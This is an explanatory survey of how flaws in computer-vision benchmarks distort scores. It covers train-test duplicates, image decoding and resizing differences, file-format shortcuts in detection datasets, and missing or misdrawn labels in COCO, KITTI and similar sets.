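In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler looked for duplicates in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. They trained a small network, used it to find the most similar training image for each test image, and had one person inspect the pairs in order of similarity. The annotator stopped after 20 pairs in a row showed different scenes. They counted as duplicates identical files, versions of the same photograph with changed colours or cropping, and pictures so similar that the difference shows only at a second glance.

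"Do We Train on Test Data? Purging CIFAR of Near-Duplicates" reports that 286 CIFAR-10 test images (2.9%) and 891 CIFAR-100 test images (8.9%) have duplicates in the training set. The higher figures in its abstract, 3.3% and 10%, also include 39 and 104 duplicates within the test sets. Estimates vary with the detection method and the definition of a duplicate, and Recht's group had earlier put the share for CIFAR-10 at 8%.

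Barz and Denzler then replaced all these test images with new ones from the collection that CIFAR came from. They called the result ciFAIR and left the training images unchanged. These are the accuracies of the six models they trained:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 94.09% | 93.57% | 72.18% | 68.66% |
| ResNet-110 | 94.74% | 94.23% | 73.95% | 70.76% |
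| Wide ResNet | 96.11% | 95.75% | 81.05% | 78.52% |
| DenseNet | 96.10% | 95.80% | 81.38% | 78.98% |
| ResNeXt | 96.44% | 96.05% | 81.62% | 79.16% |
| PyramidNet | 96.42% | 96.00% | 82.95% | 80.62% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. Only Wide ResNet and DenseNet swapped ranks, on CIFAR-10, where they had been one image apart. The two weakest models lost the most accuracy, although the researchers had worried that larger models would benefit more because they can memorise more. All six models were large enough to memorise the whole training set, and a weaker model gains more from memory because it would otherwise get more of these images wrong.

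Memorisation accounts for only part of the drop. ResNet-110 got all 286 duplicated CIFAR-10 images right, but it made 51 more mistakes on ciFAIR-10 than on CIFAR-10. It must therefore have got at least 51 of the 325 replacement images wrong. That is 16%, compared with 5% of the original test set, so the replacements are evidently harder. If they had been as easy as the other images, accuracy would have fallen by about 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.5. On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives a fall of 2.3 to 2.6 points instead of 3.2, so most of the drop there comes from the duplicates.

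Video datasets have the same problem, because people upload a video several times or include it in a compilation. Smaira and colleagues removed duplicates from Kinetics by grouping similar clips and looking through the groups. Datasets built from Kinetics can still contain some. In LOVEU's *[Official] Dataset Update*, the organisers of a 2021 competition reported removing 943 test videos (5.5% of the test set) that overlapped with training videos. They told teams that predictions for those videos would be ignored.

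New versions of a dataset can also create overlap between training and test data. *A Short Note about Kinetics-600* (2018) explains that some Kinetics-400 training clips moved to the Kinetics-600 validation set. A model trained on Kinetics-400 may therefore have already seen some of the clips used to evaluate it on Kinetics-600, although the dataset's makers expected this to make almost no difference.

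Repeated items in a test set change a score by giving some content extra weight. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks and found that near-duplicate questions made up at least half the items in 63 of them. Reducing each item's weight according to how many near-duplicates it had changed accuracy by more than 1% on 93 benchmarks. Repetition also makes sampling error larger than one would expect from the number of items, since a model that gets one copy right will usually get the others right too.

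### An audit of a radiology benchmark

Missing files can also spoil a paired comparison, which requires answers from every model on the same items. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) gives an example from its author's own work. It compares the benchmark's reported protocol with the project's files as of July 2026 and with the public release.

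In the benchmark, five multimodal language models were asked to write reports on 30 chest X-ray studies, using two prompts each, which should have produced 300 reports. One file was missing and two were empty, leaving 297. The two empty files were marked "ok" in the log, and counting them as complete gave a total of 299.

A program then converted each report into judgments on 14 possible findings, or 420 judgments for each combination of model and prompt. The original analysis deleted missing judgments from each list separately and cut all the lists to the length of the shortest, 383. As a result, judgments in the same position on two lists could be about different findings. If one model's second judgment was missing, its third was compared with another model's second, and later judgments could be misaligned too.

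Kozłowski matched the judgments by case and finding instead, which left 369 case-finding pairs with judgments for all ten combinations. Cochran's Q, a statistic that measures how much success rates differ on the same items, rose from 154.73 to 182.29. Misaligned lists make the models' mistakes look less related than they are, which lowers Q and probably explains much of the difference. After correction for multiple testing, 20 of the 45 pairs of combinations differed significantly, up from 18.

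The corrected calculation could not fix the benchmark, because the models had not received the intended inputs. Two sets of Claude reports were supposed to test different prompts, but both had used a third prompt, which affected 60 reports. Four X-rays had reached the models with black and white reversed, although the files opened without an error. The 30 studies came from only 28 patients. The public release still contained outdated model names and results after Kozłowski had corrected the manuscript.

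Kozłowski withdrew all the claims about the models' performance. By the audit's own account, one small project can't show how common such failures are, and nobody independent has repeated the check.

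## Resolution, compression and decoding

Two programs can give a model different pixels from the same undamaged JPEG file because the file stores a compressed description of the image rather than the colour of each pixel. Each program reconstructs the pixels in its own way, then resizes and crops them to fit the model.

### From one file to different pixels

To make a JPEG, software separates brightness from colour, splits the image into small blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, which saves space but permanently loses detail. Decoding reverses these steps, and most of the computation goes into turning the wave patterns back into pixels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* that some libraries do this conversion with a faster method that loses some quality. The decoded images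 look the same to a person, but some of their pixel values differ.

Colour conversion also causes differences. Models usually take a red, green and blue value for each pixel, but many hardware decoders output NV12, which stores brightness separately from colour and uses 12 bits per pixel instead of 24. NV12 saves space by keeping less colour detail, so converting back to red, green and blue doesn't quite restore the original values.

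Resizing can change the pixels much more. When a program halves an image's width and height, the centre of each new pixel falls exactly between old ones. The simplest filter, nearest neighbour, copies one old pixel for each new one, so the result depends on which way the program rounds. Wang and colleagues shrank a 6×6 test pattern to 3×3 with this filter. Pillow returned a completely black image, while OpenCV, another popular image library, returned a completely white one.

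Other filters average several pixels, 4 for bilinear and 16 for bicubic. When an image shrinks a lot, these filters still skip most of the original pixels unless the program widens the filter to cover them, which is called antialiasing. Pillow's ordinary resize function does this automatically, but OpenCV's bilinear filter does not. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed comparison of image-loading software, turns antialiasing off in two libraries so that they do the same job as the others.

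*Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) constructs pairs of different images that become identical under one resizing filter, and so give a model the same input, but remain different under all the others tested. Halving an image twice also generally gives a different result from shrinking it to a quarter in one step, as Shocher (2026) shows in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*. A laboratory that stores smaller copies of a benchmark and resizes them again will therefore usually get different pixels from one that starts with the original files.

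Finally, the program crops the image. The usual ImageNet procedure shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224×224 square. A 500×375 photograph becomes 341×256, so the crop discards more than 40% of it. Centering the square exactly would require a left margin of 58.5 pixels, so two programs that round this differently will keep squares one pixel apart.

### Measured effects on supervised classifiers

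Wang and colleagues tested 13 ImageNet classifiers on copies of the validation set that they had prepared with different software. They call the collection ImageNet-S. Switching between the decoders in Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg changed top-1 accuracy by at most 0.04 points. The resizing filter mattered more, with a gap of 1.2 to 2.0 points between the best and worst of six filters:

| Model | Pillow nearest | Pillow bilinear | OpenCV nearest | OpenCV bilinear |
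|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.76% | 77.40% | 76.73% | 78.00% |
| RegNetX-1.6G | 75.86% | 76.57% | 75.73% | 77.19% |
| RegNetX-800M | 73.46% | 74.34% | 73.39% | 75.05% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.49% | 74.18% | 73.43% | 74.83% |
| MobileNetV2-0.5 | 61.80% | 62.94% | 61.92% | 63.82% |

As long as all the models used the same filter, their ranking hardly changed. Only RegNetX-800M and ResNet-34 swapped places, and only with the nearest-neighbour filters, where their scores were about 0.03 points apart. Comparing scores from different laboratories can be misleading if the laboratories used different filters. ResNet-50 beats RegNetX-1.6G by 0.7 to 1.0 points with every filter, but it would trail by almost half a point if one laboratory tested ResNet-50 with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour filter and another tested RegNetX-1.6G with OpenCV's bilinear filter.

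All 13 models scored 0.7 to 2.0 points higher with a fourth decoder, NVIDIA's DALI, probably because at least some of them had been trained on images prepared with DALI. The 2021 study describes them as trained with Pillow, but *SysNoise* (2023), a larger study by some of the same researchers, reports identical scores for the four MobileNetV2 models and describes its models as trained with DALI.

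*SysNoise* tested more than 20 ImageNet classifiers with four decoders and 11 resizing methods. It also converted images to a brightness-and-colour format and back. This table shows how many points of accuracy some of the models lost:

| Model | Normal score | Other decoders (average) | Other resizing (average) | Other resizing (worst) | Colour conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.40% | 0.41 | 4.02 | 9.31 | 0.20 |
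| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.69 | 0.09 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43% | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| ViT-Base | 84.63% | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.27 | 0.97 |

MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, lost the most, and larger models in a family generally lost less than smaller ones. The study also reports larger combined losses, such as 3.95 points for ResNet-50, but these include the effects of changes inside the model, such as storing its numbers less precisely. In object detection, using other resizing methods lowered the average precision of a ResNet-50-based detector by a mean of 1.1 points and by up to 3.15, while using other decoders lowered it by only 0.02.

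A poor filter might lower the score by destroying detail, or the model might simply be unused to its output. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained copies of ResNet-50 with different filters and tested each copy with all of them:

| Trained with | Tested with Pillow bilinear | Tested with Pillow nearest | Tested with OpenCV bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.57% | 72.17% | 75.35% |
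| OpenCV nearest | 74.82% | 76.30% | 76.08% |
| A random mix of filters | 76.15% | 75.88% | 76.44% |

The copy trained with Pillow's bilinear filter lost 4.4 points on images resized with the nearest-neighbour filter, but the copy trained on images resized that way scored 76.3% on them. Most of the loss therefore came from the mismatch between training and test filters, and training with a mix of filters nearly eliminated the loss.

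A library's name doesn't fully specify how it decodes an image. In *SysNoise*, a ResNet-50 trained on images decoded with Pillow lost 1.1 points when FFmpeg decoded the test images, whereas the 2021 study found almost no difference between the two decoders. Different versions or settings may explain the discrepancy, so a report should state those along with the library's name.

### Sensitivity of current models

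Neither study tested image–text models or multimodal language models. More recent studies have distorted images deliberately to see how such models react.

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of distortion to the images in two multiple-choice benchmarks. On 869 questions from MMBench, which tests general visual understanding, the strongest version of a resampling distortion called "upsample" lowered the scores of nine models by 26 to 34 points. The strongest JPEG compression lowered scores by an average of 0.3 points for the Qwen3-VL models and 0.6 points for the InternVL3.5 models.

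The strongest distortions are meant to damage the image badly, so these losses can't be used to estimate how much switching from Pillow to OpenCV would lower scores. But even the mildest version of "upsample" lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points. The losses also varied enough between models to change their ranking. Qwen3-VL-4B tied for fifth on the normal images but came first under the strongest "upsample", with about 62%.

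The effect depends on how much the questions require the image. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of specialist reasoning, the same distortion lowered scores by 5.6 to 12.7 points. Removing the images lowered scores by an average of 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro and 46.7 on MMBench.

Models can also lose accuracy when an image gets bigger without losing detail. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, enlarged the images for 1,000 questions or padded them with white space. Padding an image in both directions reduced accuracy by at most 10%, but padding it in only one direction reduced accuracy by 5% to 18%, even though this added less white space. They conclude that the models handle unusually long or tall images poorly. Several models improved when the images were enlarged to 1.5 times their size, then declined at larger sizes.

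Changing the files may not affect a model that shrinks every image anyway. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) measured how blur and noise affect how much a model relies on an image. Three older models, including LLaVA-1.5, shrink every image to 336 or 224 pixels a side. Blurring the full-size images barely changed how much these models relied on them, but the same amount of blur after shrinking made them rely on the images much less. Some other models receive images at or near full size. If an evaluator shrinks a whole benchmark in advance to save space, those models could lose detail that LLaVA-1.5 would have discarded anyway.

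### When image processing gives away the answer

A mismatch that affects all the images usually lowers a model's score. But if images of one class are processed differently from the rest, a model can use traces of that processing to identify the class and score higher than it would from the content of the pictures alone.

One example is out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether a model notices unfamiliar images. The model learns from one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and must then distinguish new images of the same kind from images of other things. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.

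CIFAR-10 images are 32×32 pixels, so *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) shrank images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, and a subset of ImageNet to that size. The resized images became popular test sets, but Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) noticed in *CSI* that faulty resizing had filled them with artificial noise.

To test whether the noise gave the images away, they used a measure of smoothness that ignores what the picture shows. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

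TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j

An image's unfamiliarity score is the distance between its total variation and the average total variation of the training images. The researchers also made new test sets with a proper resizing function and compared this score with four detection methods trained on CIFAR-10 without class labels, including their own method, CSI.

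| Method | LSUN, original | LSUN, repaired | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness alone | 95.7% | 44.1% | 90.5% | 52.8% |
| Rot | 89.2% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| GOAD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.8% | 83.3% |
| Rot+Trans | 92.8% | 81.6% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| CSI | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% |

On the original LSUN set, the smoothness measure beat three of the four neural methods. On the repaired sets it did about as well as guessing, while the four neural methods lost between 4 and 12 points but kept the same ranking. However, when Tack and colleagues trained with class labels, CSI's lead over a simpler method on LSUN shrank from 3.5 points to 0.5.

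The repaired sets also contain different photographs, partly because the researchers left out ImageNet classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, so better resizing may not explain the whole drop. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) ran a cleaner test by shrinking the same 10,000 LSUN images with four Pillow filters. This table shows the percentage of LSUN images that each method mistook for familiar ones when it was set to recognise 95% of the CIFAR-10 images:

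| Method | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 1.8% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| AMP (the study's own method) | 7.1% | 13.0% | 13.9% | 14.3% |
| Energy | 28.6% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 41.5% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 45.3% |

Changing only the resampling filter moves the Gram-matrix method from first place with nearest-neighbour, which leaves the most artefacts, to last place with bicubic and Lanczos.

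Researchers have been slow to stop using the flawed sets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (2021) reports results on both versions of LSUN, but *Towards Reliable AI Model Deployments* (2023) still includes the resized LSUN and ImageNet sets in its test data.

### Real photographs and generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images can take a similar shortcut. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) compared six datasets for training and testing such detectors. In all six, most real photographs were JPEG-compressed, while the generated images were saved as PNG files, which lose no detail. In most of the datasets, the real photographs also varied in size, while each generator's images were all one size.

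GenImage is a dataset for training and testing detectors of AI-generated images. Its real photographs come from ImageNet, and most have a JPEG quality setting of 96. Its generated images come from eight generators and measure 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels a side, depending on the generator. Researchers usually train a detector on images from one generator and then test it on images from all eight.

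When the researchers compressed the test images at quality 95, the average accuracy of ResNet-50 detectors was 53.9%, barely better than guessing. The detectors now mistook many generated images for real ones. They could have been relying on JPEG traces, but compression might also have erased genuine signs of a generator.

The researchers therefore repeated the test with real photographs of faces stored as PNG files, which contain no traces of a generator that compression could erase. A detector trained on images from Midjourney correctly classified 80.5% of the PNG files as real. This share rose to 94.8% after JPEG compression at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60, so the compression itself made the detector more likely to classify images as real.

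Detectors also made more mistakes on real photographs that were about the same size as the generated images they were trained on. The detector trained on 128×128 BigGAN images, for example, did well on most photographs but poorly on very small ones.

To remove both shortcuts, the researchers selected real training photographs with a quality setting of 96 and sides of 450 to 550 pixels. They paired these with 512×512 generated images compressed at the same quality. They didn't simply compress everything again, because the real photographs would then have been compressed twice and the generated ones once, which leaves another difference to learn. The new training sets were less than a quarter of the original size, but the detectors' average accuracy across the eight generators rose:

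| Detector | Original training images | Matched training images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 82.7% |
| Swin-T | 74.1% | 85.8% |

Removing the size shortcut raised the score because the shortcut helps only when the test images have the same size as the training images, and it causes errors on images from generators with other output sizes. Accuracy fell where the sizes matched. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on images from Wukong, which are also 512×512, so their earlier scores there had been too high.

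The comparison is imperfectly controlled. For the new detectors, the researchers also compressed the PNG test images at quality 96, and the real test photographs still varied in size. The training data may contain other shortcuts. For instance, Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a collection of web images, so a detector might learn to distinguish the style of LAION's pictures from that of ImageNet's.

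Later studies have chosen their test data more carefully. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a dataset of uncompressed real and generated images, along with 10,000 GenImage pictures whose real and generated halves have similar JPEG quality. To keep the subjects similar, it adds datasets whose images were generated from descriptions of real photographs. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed real photographs, so readers can see whether a detector depends on differences in compression.

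### Predicting the label from the file alone

An evaluator can check a benchmark for such shortcuts by trying to predict its labels from each file's format, width, height and size in bytes, without using the picture itself. The evaluator trains a simple classifier on these values for half of the images and tests it on the other half. A decision tree, which sorts files by a series of conditions such as whether the width is exactly 512 pixels, is enough.

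The result has to be compared with chance, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. If the test half contains 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images, chance is 50%. Luck alone would rarely move the result by more than 2.2 points, so an accuracy of 55% shows that the files carry information about the labels. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure is a useful check, because the accuracy should fall back to about 50%.

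A rule that labels every PNG file as generated and every JPEG file as real would classify nearly all of GenImage correctly. Even if someone converted all the files to JPEG, their dimensions would still identify most of the Stable Diffusion images, since few photographs measure exactly 512×512.

A benchmark can contain shortcuts even when the result is near chance. The resized LSUN images had the same dimensions as the CIFAR-10 images, and the faulty resizing was detectable only in their pixels. In one of the six datasets that Grommelt and colleagues compared, the real photographs had been resized to 256×256, the same size as the generated images, and saved as PNG files. Format and dimensions don't distinguish these photographs from the generated images, but their pixels can still contain traces of the earlier JPEG compression. The test is therefore worth repeating with simple pixel statistics,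 such as the smoothness measure that Tack and colleagues used.

A result above chance doesn't prove that the benchmark is faulty. Photographers may hold the camera vertically for a lighthouse and horizontally for a train, so an image's shape can be a legitimate clue to its subject. The smoothness measure also scored 85.9% on a set of house-number photographs that Tack and colleagues did not identify as faulty, possibly because close-ups of digits really are smoother than CIFAR-10's pictures.

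To find out whether a model uses the shortcut, the evaluator has to change the files but keep the subjects the same, as Grommelt and colleagues did with the face photographs. If compressing a real photograph changes the model's answer from "generated" to "real", the model is responding to the compression.

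## Missing boxes in detection benchmarks and the wrong answers they pass on

An object detector has to find every object of certain classes in an image and draw a box around each one. To score it fairly, a benchmark needs a box for every such object. When annotators overlook an object, a detector that finds it loses points, and the mistake can carry over to other benchmarks that reuse the boxes.

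### How average precision treats a missing label

A detector gives each of its boxes a class and a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a labelled object of the same class closely enough and no earlier box has already matched that object. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

To calculate average precision (AP) for one class, the evaluator sorts the detector's boxes by confidence and goes down the list. At each correct box, the evaluator notes the precision, which is the share of boxes up to that point that are correct. AP is the sum of these precisions divided by the number of labelled objects, so an object that the detector never finds adds nothing. (The usual software also smooths the values, which hardly matters here.)

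Suppose a few photographs show five cups, and a detector returns five boxes. Boxes 1, 2, 3 and 5 contain cups, box 4 contains a shadow, and the detector misses the remaining cup. The precision is 1 at each of the first three boxes and 4/5 at the last, so:

AP = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0)/5 = 76%

Now suppose the annotators forgot to label the cup in box 2. The evaluator counts that box as a false alarm, and the precision drops to 2/3 at box 3 and 3/5 at box 5:

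AP = (1 + 0.67 + 0.6 + 0)/4 = 57%

The effect depends on which cup the annotators forgot:

| Forgotten cup | AP |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| The one in box 2 | 57% |
| The one in box 5 | 75% |
| The one the detector missed | 95% |

A missing label lowers a detector's score most when the detector is confident about the object. If the detector also misses the object, the missing label raises its score. Adding the missing boxes to a benchmark can therefore move scores in either direction.

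The best-known detection benchmark is COCO (Common Objects in Context), a set of everyday photographs with labels for 80 classes. Its official score is the average AP over all 80 classes and ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95. A predicted box with an IoU of 0.72 counts as correct at five of these thresholds and as a false alarm at the other five, so a badly drawn label also lowers the score.

### Four benchmarks relabelled

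Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled COCO's validation images, all or most of Pascal VOC (20 everyday classes) and Cityscapes (street scenes), and the public part of KITTI (street scenes filmed from a car). They bought 5,000 hours of work from an annotation company in India and split the task into three stages:

1. For each image and class, three annotators in turn marked every object with a point. They could see the earlier points, and their instructions were to add anything missing and to include doubtful cases.
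2. One annotator drew a box around each point, and another checked or corrected it.
3. At least 11 annotators said which class the object in the box belonged to, or that they couldn't tell.

The votes give each object a probability for every class. If 9 of 11 annotators choose "van" and 2 choose "car", the object has about an 82% probability of being a van. The researchers then merged duplicate boxes and adjusted the votes to correct for annotators' tendency to accept whatever class is suggested on screen. They included an object in the new labels if one class had a probability above 50%.

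| Benchmark | Original objects | New objects | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% |

On COCO, people, books, carrots, chairs and apples account for 78% of the net increase in objects, with carrots rising from 371 to 2,039. These objects appear in groups, and COCO's original annotators marked up to ten objects of a class in an image and could then paint over the rest as a single "crowd" region. COCO's scoring software ignores detections inside such regions, so some of the "missing" books and carrots never lowered a detector's score.

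The researchers' own quality check also suggests that 40% is on the high side. Experts searched 600 COCO images for objects without a box and found that the original labels lacked 13.1% of the visible objects, so adding them would increase the total by about 15%. On the other three benchmarks, the same kind of check implies more missing objects than the relabelling added, which makes sense because the new annotators overlooked some too. The experts counted 7.8 objects per COCO image, while the new labels average 10.3, so the experts probably didn't count every item in a dense group.

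### Missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong classes

Penquitt and colleagues sorted the differences between the old and new labels into three kinds. They call an object missing if no original box overlaps it by more than an IoU of 0.1, and misaligned if the best original box has an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. A wrong class means that an old and a new box nearly coincide but have different classes. These are the counts for all objects, as a share of the original number of boxes:

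| Benchmark | Missing | Misaligned | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |

A stricter count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class has a probability of at least 80%:

| Benchmark | Missing | Misaligned | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
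| COCO | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The researchers conclude that missing boxes are the main kind of error in all four benchmarks, which is true if one counts every distant car and half-hidden book. Among larger, unmistakable objects, misaligned boxes are more common than missing ones in every benchmark except Cityscapes, where the annotators of the training images added boxes but did not change the old ones.

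Wrong classes are rare under both counts, although the tables probably understate them, because a wrong class counts only if the two boxes fit closely. An expert who checked 200 of COCO's original labels directly found 6 (3%) that were certainly wrong. That is still far below the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet's validation set. COCO's classes, such as dog and horse, are easier to tell apart than ImageNet's breeds of terrier.

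### Detector scores before and after

Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors on both sets of labels, using only new objects with a class probability of at least 80%. Three of the detectors are open-vocabulary models, which take class names as text and can search for classes they have no training boxes for. The other three learned from each benchmark's original training boxes.

| Detector | COCO | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes | KITTI |
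|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (open-vocabulary) | 56.9 → 52.1 | 80.0 → 73.8 | 34.2 → 43.8 | 29.2 → 39.4 |
| YOLOv8-World (open-vocabulary) | 44.5 → 43.8 | 69.6 → 65.4 | 24.1 → 30.4 | 19.9 → 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT (open-vocabulary) | 28.7 → 28.6 | 52.8 → 49.2 | 11.6 → 13.8 | 9.3 → 9.6 |
| RT-DETR | 52.4 → 47.2 | 70.3 → 64.2 | 38.2 → 42.5 | 78.5 → 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 51.7 → 47.8 | 74.4 → 67.4 | 38.1 → 44.4 | 74.7 → 26.7 |
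| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 → 43.1 | 61.2 → 55.6 | 35.9 → 41.0 | 65.3 → 26.7 |

On COCO, all six scores fell, so the detectors must have missed many of the objects that the first annotators missed. The added objects are mostly small. Grounding DINO's AP on small objects dropped from 40.1 to 28.0, while its AP on large ones barely changed, from 72.6 to 72.9. Its overall score may have fallen by only 4.8 points partly because COCO weights all classes equally. People, books, carrots, chairs and apples account for most of the growth in COCO's labels but make up only a sixteenth of the score.

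The detectors' ranking on COCO stayed nearly the same. Two adjacent pairs swapped places (RT-DETR with YOLOv8, and Faster R-CNN with YOLOv8-World), and the largest lead lost was 2.6 points. On Pascal VOC, one pair swapped.

Every detector scored higher on Cityscapes, and Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to second. Some of the improvement comes from removing doubtful objects. In the validation set, bicycles rose from 1,175 to 1,872, but cars fell from 4,667 to 4,074 because annotators could not agree on what some boxes showed. Lowering the minimum probability from 80% to 50% reduces Grounding DINO's new score to 40.2, so more than a third of its 9.6-point gain comes from leaving out objects that people find hard to identify.

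### KITTI's "don't care" regions

On KITTI, RT-DETR lost 51 points, and Grounding DINO, which had trailed it by 49, now leads by 12. Penquitt and colleagues write that the KITTI-trained detectors overfit to their training data and don't generalise to the task.

But KITTI's makers never tried to box everything. They marked some parts of the images as "don't care" regions, where they deliberately left objects unlabelled, and a detector trained on KITTI learns to ignore what tends to appear there. The new annotators boxed objects in these regions like any others. The researchers acknowledge this and also counted the missing objects outside the regions:

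| Objects counted | Missing, whole image | Missing, outside "don't care" regions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22,710 (57.4%) | 6,650 (16.8%) |
| At least 40 pixels tall, probability at least 80% | 961 (2.4%) | 397 (1.0%) |

About 70% of the missing objects are in areas that KITTI had set aside, and most of the rest are small or doubtful. By the strict count, KITTI's annotators missed about one clear object for every hundred they boxed.

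Missing boxes can't account for all of the change, because scores also changed on large objects, where few boxes were missing. RT-DETR's AP on large objects fell from 80.2 to 44.4, and Grounding DINO's rose from 36.2 to 67.5. The two sets of labels must also differ in how they draw boxes or define classes. KITTI has no published labelling rules, so the researchers wrote their own after looking through the data. The class "person sitting" then grew from 222 objects to 1,030, and it determines a seventh of the score because it is one of seven classes.

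A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers trained RT-DETR on the new KITTI labels, its score rose by 34.1 points on the new labels and fell by 44.0 on the old ones. The other two detectors behaved the same way. On Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, where the old and new labels are more alike, changing the training labels moved scores by less than 3 points. A detector evidently learns whichever labelling convention it is trained on, and the two conventions differ greatly on KITTI.

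RT-DETR's old score measures how well it finds what KITTI's makers asked for, while the new one measures something they had partly excluded, so it is misleading to say that KITTI inflated the score by 51 points. Grounding DINO's improvement does suggest that the new labels are closer to the ordinary meaning of the class names, though it may overstate the difference. KITTI's official scoring ignores detections in "don't care" regions, but the researchers followed COCO's scoring rules. If they didn't add an exception, every car that Grounding DINO found in those regions lowered its old score.

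### Redrawn outlines on COCO

COCO also has an outline for each object, which a model has to reproduce pixel by pixel. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) looked through thousands of these outlines in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*. The edges are coarse because the original annotators clicked around each object to make a polygon, and the holes in scissor handles are filled in because the tool couldn't cut them out. Outlines of dining tables only sometimes include the plates on them. They also found 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines, many of them one object with two labels, such as an armchair labelled as both "chair" and "couch".

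To make their corrected version, COCO-ReM, they redrew every object's outline with Segment Anything, a model that outlines whatever a user points to. They checked all the validation outlines by eye and redid about 900. They then added missing objects, mostly from LVIS, a more thorough labelling of the same photographs. This increased the number of objects in the validation set by 11%, to 40,689. That increase is closer to what Penquitt and colleagues' experts found than to 40%.

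All 50 detectors that they tested scored higher on COCO-ReM, although all had learned from the old outlines. The table shows some of them:

| Detector | Type | COCO | COCO-ReM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneFormer (InternImage-H) | query-based | 52.0 | 59.7 | +7.7 |
| Cascade ViTDet-H | region-based | 51.0 | 56.7 | +5.7 |
| Cascade ViTDet-L | region-based | 50.0 | 55.4 | +5.4 |
| Mask2Former (Swin-L) | query-based | 49.7 | 56.4 | +6.7 |
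| OneFormer (DiNAT-L) | query-based | 49.2 | 56.5 | +7.3 |
| Mask R-CNN (ResNet-50) | region-based | 37.1 | 39.1 | +2.0 |

Region-based detectors find a box and then outline the object inside it, while query-based detectors produce outlines for the whole image directly. The query-based outlines tend to be sharper. The query-based models gained the most, and Mask2Former and the smaller OneFormer overtook Cascade ViTDet-L.

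Scores rose on COCO-ReM but fell after the relabelling by Penquitt's group, because COCO-ReM corrected the objects' outlines as well as adding missing objects. Singh and colleagues measured the two corrections separately on four strong detectors. Redrawing the outlines raised the average AP from 49.6 to 57.3, and adding the LVIS objects then lowered it to 55.6. They attribute the drop to the larger number of objects, but it would also be expected if detectors miss many of the objects that COCO's annotators missed. The drop agrees with the result from Penquitt's group, but the gain from better outlines was much larger.

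Most of the gain comes from the strict IoU thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, the old and new scores are about the same, since a coarse outline still overlaps the right area enough to count as a match. At 0.9, an exact outline from a model is marked wrong if the label is sloppy.

One reason for caution about the new ranking is that a model drew the new outlines, so a detector that draws in a similar style might gain for that reason alone. Checking the outlines by eye removes bad ones but doesn't remove the model's style. On the other hand, in an earlier test that Singh and colleagues cite, people preferred Segment Anything's outlines to those of a ViTDet model that scored higher on COCO, so the old scores were evidently not a good guide to which outlines people consider better.

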